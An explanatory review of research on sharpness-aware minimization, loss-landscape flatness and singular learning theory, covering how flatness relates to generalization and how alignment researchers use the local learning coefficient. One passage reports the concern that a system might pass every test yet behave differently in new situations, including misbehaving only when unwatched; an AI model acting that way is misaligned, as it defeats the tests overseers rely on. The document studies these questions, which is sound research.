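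SAM improved test accuracy most when training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, ordinary training reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test data and SAM reached 77.9%.

### Do the gains come from flatness?

SAM finds flatter minima. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. But Foret and colleagues also found that following SAM's stated objective more closely hardly improved accuracy. When they searched for the worst point with five gradient steps instead of one, the estimated sharpness rose from 0.17 to 2.26, so the single step had missed most of it. Yet the test error stayed at 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 16.72% to 16.60% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy did improve when they computed a separate perturbation for each small group of examples, although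 the bound concerns a single perturbation for the whole training set.

A flatter endpoint can even be less accurate. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analyzed SAM close to a minimum with zero training loss and derived a limit on the curvature at which it can remain stable:

λ_max ≤ ∛(bΓ / (2ρη²))

Here b is the batch size and Γ is a bound on the size of the gradient. Other things equal, making the radius eight times as large halves the limit. Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, and larger radii did lead to lower curvature across batch sizes and learning rates. Past some point, test accuracy fell while the minima kept getting flatter. They attribute the drop to the straight-slope approximation breaking down, and propose adjusting the radius ρ during training according to the approximation error.

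Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, constructed cases in which flatness cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. Their inputs are lists of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. A network with one layer of hidden ReLU units learns this from 100 examples. If it fits them all exactly under squared error, the trace of its Hessian is

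(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output for example i with respect to the weights. Only the training examples enter this formula, so whether flatness constrains the output elsewhere depends on the architecture.

Biases are constants that a network adds to the inputs of its hidden units. If the network has no biases, every flattest solution generalizes once there are somewhat more training examples than input dimensions. Adding biases allows one of the flattest solutions to memorize the training examples instead. This solution has one hidden unit per training example, and the bias keeps that unit at zero for every other input, so the network outputs zero for anything new. Another solution uses four hidden units, one for each combination of the input's first two numbers, and is always right. Both solutions have a trace of about 22.3, the lowest possible.

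Wen and colleagues then trained such networks using SAM with a batch size of 1. Without biases, the network generalized perfectly. With biases, SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on test data. In a third architecture, which normalizes the hidden layer's output, memorizing and generalizing solutions are again equally flat. SAM still found one that generalizes almost perfectly, so something in SAM other than minimizing sharpness must explain this result.

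One candidate explanation is the order in which SAM learns features. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input xᵢ by a product of weights uᵢvᵢ and add up the results. On a single training example with features (1, 2), gradient descent comes to rely on the larger feature, while SAM can rely on the smaller one at first and shift later. This happens because dividing by the gradient's norm strengthens small features early in training. In a version of SAM that perturbs every weight by the same amount ρ, weights that start below ρ shrink to zero while those above it grow. If ρ = 1 and the weights start at 1.1 for the smaller feature and 0.9 for the larger, the network ends up using only the smaller feature. With a single layer, SAM and gradient descent end up with the same classifier. Moon and colleagues suggest that early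 reliance on small features may explain why SAM learns unusual examples better, but they prove this effect only for these very simple networks.

### Does flatness predict test error?

SAM's success would be easier to credit to flatness if flatter networks generally generalized better. Foret and colleagues cited a comparison of 40 measures on small convolutional networks, in which a sharpness measure was the best predictor of generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on larger and newer networks, mainly transformers, using adaptive sharpness to rule out rescaling effects. In their main ImageNet experiments, they searched for the highest loss they could reach by changing each weight by at most 0.2% of its size.

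They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. Their rank correlation compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the sharper network always has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and 0 if the two outcomes are equally common.

The first experiment used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different regularization and data augmentation, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Networks trained with dropout or a similar technique differed in sharpness from the rest, but the two groups did not correspond to low and high test error. When class scores were not normalized, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

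The next set was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. All but one had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best ones on ordinary ImageNet test images could not be identified by their sharpness. On three shifted test sets, which contain sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, flatter networks consistently did worse.

They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task with different random seeds. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but differed greatly on harder sentences, with test errors ranging from 45% to 95% on one group. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

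These failures could have come from the use of transformers, the size of the data sets, or networks that had not fully fitted their training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones clearly did better. Across augmentation groups, the relation was inconsistent, with correlations of 0.30 and −0.36 for two versions of the sharpness measure. Vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and some with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness. Neither hypothesis held in any of these settings, which is strong evidence against using flatness to choose among networks trained in different ways.

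### The learning rate as a common cause

The learning rate may explain much of this pattern, because gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At curvature 150, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.5, so the weights overshoot but get closer. At curvature 250, the factor is −1.5, so the weights move away.

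Training on the full data set brings the largest eigenvalue to about this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that if the learning rate then drops, the eigenvalue immediately starts rising toward the new, higher limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces training at the limit in a simple function and explains why the final curvature is just below the limit.

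Flatness therefore partly reflects the learning rate, which also affects accuracy in other ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises, especially among networks trained in similar ways. High learning rates can improve generalization when ResNets are trained from scratch, so flatness appears to help. When CLIP is fine-tuned on a new task, however, a high learning rate overwrites features that it learned from a far larger data set and that cope better with shifted images, so flatness appears to hurt. Batch size and momentum have a similar effect because they also change the amount of noise in training. Studies that vary all of these settings may therefore be measuring one cause several times.

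### Why the right measure depends on the data

Even without this confound, no single measure of flatness would work for every task. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network, whose output depends only on the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With standardized inputs and a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|.

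The solution β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its entries sum to 1 rather than 2, but it is sharper in the worst case, because its largest entry is 1 rather than 0.5. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter for the true answer, while a small maximum is better if all of them matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The average measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and the worst-case measure could rank the networks in the opposite order. Choosing between the measures required knowing what the solution looked like, which nobody knows for a large network trained on photographs or text.

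### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) is one of two recent papers that defend a narrower link between flatness and generalization. It studies data in which the target depends on only a few directions of the input (a multi-index model), and shows that rescaling cannot make every bad solution flat. Among ReLU networks that fit the data, those whose hidden weights point away from the relevant directions remain sharper than the flattest by a factor of order √n, or about 100 for 10,000 examples. The main theorem is that when the target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, every network that is nearly as flat as possible generalizes. The theorem requires a two-layer network, Gaussian inputs, an activation such as ReLU, very little label noise, and a target that such a network can approximate almost exactly.

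Vardhan and colleagues argue that the memorizing network of Wen and colleagues does not contradict their theorem because it depends on inputs made of 1s and −1s. This is not convincing, because the construction only needs every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the case Vardhan and colleagues analyze, d Gaussian points in d dimensions, this holds with probability 1. Even without biases, a network can then give each example its own hidden unit and reach the lowest possible trace while doing badly on new inputs. It is therefore safest to apply the theorem only to networks whose hidden weights are chosen independently of the training examples. Vardhan and colleagues' experiments also drew the hidden weights at random and fitted only the output weights.

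Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tried to establish cause and effect by intervening in training. They first studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness appeared just as generalization began. Neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class's internal features, began earlier, during memorization. They then trained image classifiers with an added reward for sharpness. Accuracy stayed around 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 78% at best, and around 38% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training and added standard regularization, accuracy recovered and the networks became much flatter. Preventing neural collapse, by contrast, did not hurt generalization.

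This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that flatness is necessary. A network with 60% accuracy on ten classes still generalizes to a large extent. The reward for sharpness takes effect only while the network's predictions are uncertain, so it works against the training loss and may reduce accuracy by interfering with learning. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatter minima doesn't substantially improve generalization. They suggest that ordinary training already finds minima that are flat enough, and they limit their conclusions to classifiers and fairly small language models.

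The loss around a large language model's weights can be flat or sharp, depending on the direction in which the weights change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested their knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. Changes of the same size in the worst direction destroyed every ability, even when the changes were the smallest tested.

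High dimension makes this combination possible. The effect of a random step on the loss depends on the average curvature over all directions, while the effect of a worst-case step depends on the largest curvature. If 1,000 of 7 billion directions had curvature 100 and the rest had none, the largest curvature would be 7 million times the average.

The flat-bottomed basins appear in benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong, but the likelihood the model assigns to text changes smoothly, so part of the flatness comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring cannot explain all of it, because an answer's wording often changes within a basin while the answer stays correct. Larger models have wider basins, but they also differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so this does not show that a wider basin makes a model more accurate.

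## How do alignment researchers use basin broadness and singular learning theory?

Two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. For example, in *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained networks to recognize correctly nested brackets, but left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as ")(". A network can get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets, so only its answers on the omitted sequences show which rule it uses.

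In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, faces the same problem on a larger scale. A system can pass every test by working as its developers intended, or by working in some other way that leads to different behavior in new situations. Alignment researchers therefore want to know which solution training will select from those that fit the data, and some have looked for the answer in the shape of the loss.

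### Broad basins and lost information

The simplest argument that basin broadness matters is that more random starting points lead into a broad basin than a narrow one, so training is more likely to end in the broad one. This is only a rule of thumb, because more training runs can end in a narrow minimum at the foot of a long slope than in a broad one behind a ridge.

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) tried to explain which solutions have broad basins. In a network with N weights, one output and k training examples, where k is smaller than N, holding the output on one example fixed usually removes one direction in which the weights can move, so at least N − k directions remain. More remain if the output's gradient on one example is a linear combination of its gradients on the others, because fixing that output then removes no new direction. With 100 weights and 20 examples,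 at least 80 directions leave the outputs unchanged to first order, and 85 do if five of the gradients are redundant. For squared error at zero training loss, these are exactly the directions in which the Hessian gives zero curvature.

Gradients become redundant when a network discards information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, every later weight affects both outputs in the same way, so the gradients of the two outputs can differ only in the earlier weights. A network that discards irrelevant details in its early layers should therefore be in a flatter basin.

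In Hebbar's own tests, on networks with about 20 weights and 4 examples, the number of flat directions did not predict well which solution training found. In the comments, Spencer Becker-Kahn pointed out that the central result is a standard theorem about smooth functions and that its link to the Hessian needs extra conditions, such as squared error. He doubted that facts true of almost any smooth function would reveal much about deep learning. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only groundwork for the claim about information loss. The guarantee of N − k flat directions also fails when there are more examples than weights, as is usual for language models.

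*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* (2024) gives another reason to drop the Hessian. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is JᵀAJ, where J contains the gradients of all the outputs and A depends only on the loss function, so everything specific to the network is in J. J also gives the neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the output on another. That effect is more closely related to generalization than total curvature is. If two examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), learning one leaves the output on the other unchanged, whereas if both have the gradient (1, 0), learning one changes both outputs equally. The trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, is the same in both cases.

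A commenter replied that second derivatives also miss part of the geometry. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their minimum, but w⁶ has the broader basin.

### From curvature to a volume exponent

Singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function, handles such cases. It describes a minimum by how quickly the surrounding low-loss region shrinks as the tolerated loss ε falls. Here are three losses for two weights a and b that each range from −1 to 1:

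| Loss | Area with loss below 0.0001 | Area with loss below 0.000001 | Area shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | ε |
| a² | 0.04 | 0.004 | √ε |
| a²b² | 0.22 | 0.03 | √ε · log(1/ε) |

For a very broad class of losses, the volume near a minimum follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2025) introduced it, along with a way to estimate it in large networks. It is 1 for a² + b² and ½ for the other two losses, which differ only in the logarithm. When the data determine all d weights and the loss is quadratic, λ is d/2. Each direction that doesn't affect the loss lowers λ by ½, and a direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ contributes only ¼. For a²b², the Hessian is all zeros where both weights are zero, so curvature alone would imply that the weights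 are unconstrained there, but λ is still ½.

Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not affect the LLC. Such a change stretches volumes by a varying factor, but close to the minimum that factor stays between two positive constants, so the change can alter c but not the power of ε. Rescaling the weights is one such change. The loss (ab − 1)² therefore has an LLC of ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although its curvature is 50 times as high at the second point. The constant c still matters at any actual tolerance, since the low-loss band is about 7 times as narrow at the second point.

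### Trading loss against simplicity

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one weight setting. After seeing n examples, it gives each setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)). Around a minimum w*, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than about 1/n count almost fully, and much worse ones hardly count. The total probability of the region is thus roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume at ε = 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

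F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

The learner favors the region with the lowest free energy, F. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and an LLC of 100, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and an LLC of 60. At 100,000 examples, F is about 2,151 for A and 1,891 for B, so the learner favors B despite its higher loss. At 1,000,000 examples, F is about 11,382 for A and 12,829 for B, so the learner favors A. The preference switches at about 250,000 examples. If the losses were equal, the learner would favor B regardless of the amount of data.

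The term λ log n is also a description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the minimum description length principle to singular models by giving shorter codes to functions that occupy more of the weight space. If the model can represent the true distribution, the total message exceeds the shortest possible one by λ log n plus smaller terms. In the classical theory, this excess is (d/2) log n for every function, so it cannot be used to distinguish simple solutions from complex ones within the same network.

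Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a danger in this preference for simplicity. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so the behavior developers intended may well need more effective weights than a shortcut that matches it on most training inputs. Training on too few examples can then favor the shortcut, even if the intended behavior fits the data best. A low LLC indicates that a solution is simple for a particular architecture, but not whether its aims are good or bad. A system that misbehaves only when nobody is watching may even have a higher LLC, because it may need extra machinery to detect when it is being watched.

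### Measuring the LLC in language models

Nobody can compute the LLC of a large network exactly. Lau and colleagues' estimator adds noise to gradient descent to sample weights w near the trained weights w*, favoring those with low loss:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w*))

Here β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. In a quadratic basin, samples spread further along shallow directions than along steep ones, so each direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss regardless of its curvature. Multiplying by nβ then gives ½ per direction, which matches the theory.

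Urdshals and colleagues checked these estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss rose by 0.5. A solution with a higher LLC should need a finer grid, because its low-loss region is smaller. In models with up to 6.9 billion weights, the required precision increased roughly linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 for the checkpoints included in the fit. But both quantities rise during training, so a shared trend could produce much of this agreement. The test also compares two ways of disturbing the weights and does not measure performance on new data.

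Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual sampling settings moved each weight in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples did not describe the neighborhood of the trained solution. When they sampled only where the predictions stayed nearly the same, terms beyond curvature typically contributed about 0.03% of the LLC estimate. The estimate reduced to half the soft rank, the smoothed count of Hessian eigenvalues described earlier. That count kept growing as they lowered the threshold for counting an eigenvalue, because no gap in the eigenvalues separated constrained directions from free ones. At the scales they could measure, SLT therefore added almost nothing to curvature in this model, and they could not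 identify a single value as its LLC.

They also tested whether the LLC identifies the parts of the model that matter for a task. For bracket completion, they estimated the LLC of each of 144 components and compared it with the effect of switching that component off. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Does training select solutions with a low LLC?

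Grokking offers a direct test, because a single training run passes through a memorizing solution and then a generalizing one. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random seeds. The LLC, estimated from training data alone, rose and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. The trace of the Hessian also rose and then fell, but once accuracy leveled off, the trace began to rise again while the LLC kept falling. The networks therefore became sharper by the usual measure without losing accuracy.

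Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these do not show that the generalizing solution has the lower value, so the evidence that the LLC falls comes from measurement. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for memorization, counting only the output weights, and 80,896 for a typical generalizing solution, counting all the weights. A generalizing solution that uses fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower LLC. Wider networks ended with higher LLCs even though networks of every width generalized, so the LLC cannot rank networks of different sizes.

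Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which training moved in the opposite direction. Transformers learning to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input first approached a general solution with a lower LLC, then settled on a memorizing one with a higher LLC. If more training acts like more data, this resembles the switch from B to A as data accumulate. But in grokking the data set stays fixed, and free energy then determines only which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, not when gradient descent will move to it.

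Wang and Murfet used the LLC to steer networks toward one bracket rule or the other. For each training example, they estimated how much the LLC of the nesting solution and of the counting solution would rise if that example had more weight. They then added examples of the types with the largest differences between the two estimates and trained 100 new networks on each modified data set. Both rules give the same answer on every added example, so the labels don't favor either rule. A network scores near 1 on the omitted sequences if it checks nesting and near 0 if it counts.

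With the original data, the average score was 0.31. Wang and Murfet first added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These raised the nesting solution's LLC and barely changed the counting solution's, and all 100 networks learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. They then added sequences with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, intending to raise the counting solution's LLC, but these lowered both LLCs, the nesting solution's by more, and the average score rose to 0.50.

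In both cases, the networks shifted toward the solution whose LLC had become relatively lower. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Wang and Murfet chose the data to produce a particular change in behavior. But new examples alter every step of training, so the LLC may have predicted the shift without causing it. The second result also shows that the method can fail to change the LLC as planned, even on a very small task.

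### Does SLT explain generalization?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that a low LLC need not go with a simple function. A model with one weight is enough to see this:

f(x) = x⁴ + w³(1 − x⁴)

The model gives x⁴ at w = 0 and the constant 1 at w = 1, and every w fits a training example with input 1 and answer 1. Keeping w³ within 0.001 of 0 lets w vary by 0.1 in either direction, while keeping it within 0.001 of 1 allows only about 0.0003. The LLC is therefore 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant, so a Bayesian learner favors x⁴, the more complicated function. Skalse's own example, a polynomial whose coefficients are products of weights, works less well because each of its five coefficients adds 1/2 to the LLC whether it is 0 or 1, so the competing solutions tie at 5/2.

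Skalse concludes that what a network learns depends on its prior over weights and on how its architecture turns weights into functions, and that SLT's general theorems explain too little about either. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of several of the papers above, largely agreed. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than it needs can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. He added that the LLC measures how hard a function is to specify within a given model, which is different from how simple the function is in itself. Skalse accepted that functions that are easier to specify in a neural network are probably also simpler, but regards this as an extra assumption that needs its own explanation. The exchange leaves the LLC as a possible measure of what a network has learned, without a proof that networks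 are biased toward functions people would consider simple.

Another criticism, made in Dmitry Vaintrob's *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is that the theory relies on the limit of unlimited data. A reader replied that Vaintrob was confusing two idealizations, letting the number of examples grow and replacing the loss on the sample with the average over all possible data. With finite data, the LLC can fail to describe how a learner behaves. The loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an LLC of ½, but its quadratic term dominates only when w is within 0.01 of zero, where the loss is below about 0.00000002. With far fewer than 50 million examples, a learner would behave as if the LLC were ¼.

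Singular points can also dominate the low-loss area only when the loss tolerance is very small. In the a²b² example, the two valleys cross where both weights are zero. The square around this crossing where both weights are below 0.1 in size holds 18% of the low-loss area at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and 69% at 10⁻¹². This supports Skalse's doubt that a network's behavior can be understood from its most singular points alone.

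Researchers disagree about how much it matters that networks learn by gradient descent rather than by Bayesian updating. Skalse considers the two similar enough in practice. A commenter on his post thought the difference mattered more than the infinite-data limit, because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize even though a generalizing solution exists. Another reader replied that a Bayesian learner also gives memorization some probability, though that probability would usually be tiny. With equal losses, 1,000 examples and an LLC gap of only 10, the formula gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against memorization.

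*My impression of singular learning theory* raises the related question of what would draw SGD to singular points. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and Bayesian learning a hypothesis. This correspondence can fail, as it does in the solvable model described earlier, where SGD moves to sharp minima because its gradients fluctuate less there.

### Inputs from outside the training distribution

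The standard results of SLT assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, although alignment researchers worry most about inputs that do not. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a bound without this assumption. Pick any weight setting w as a reference. For a Bayesian learner that predicts n yes-or-no answers in turn, the total error in bits satisfies

learner's error ≤ error of w + nε + log₂(V / V_w(ε))

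V is the volume of all allowed weight settings, and V_w(ε) is the volume of the settings whose log-probabilities match those of the reference w to within ε on every possible input. Each matching setting gives the observed answers at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w gives them. The learner averages over all settings, so it cannot do much worse than w. If the matching settings fill a fraction 2^(−10,000) of the weight space, the last term is 10,000 bits, no matter how the inputs change over time.

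The guarantee is weaker than it looks for a deployed system because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A learner could predict almost perfectly during training and make many of its mistakes after the inputs change. The guarantee also assumes that the learner is given the right answer after each prediction and updates on it, which most deployed networks do not do. In the bracket task, a learner that had settled on counting would get the omitted sequences wrong until corrections changed its predictions.

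Requiring agreement on every possible input also makes V_w(ε) smaller than the volume that defines the LLC, which requires a close match only on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq leaves open how much smaller V_w(ε) is in real networks, whether it shrinks as a power of ε, and whether researchers could estimate it by the same kind of sampling.
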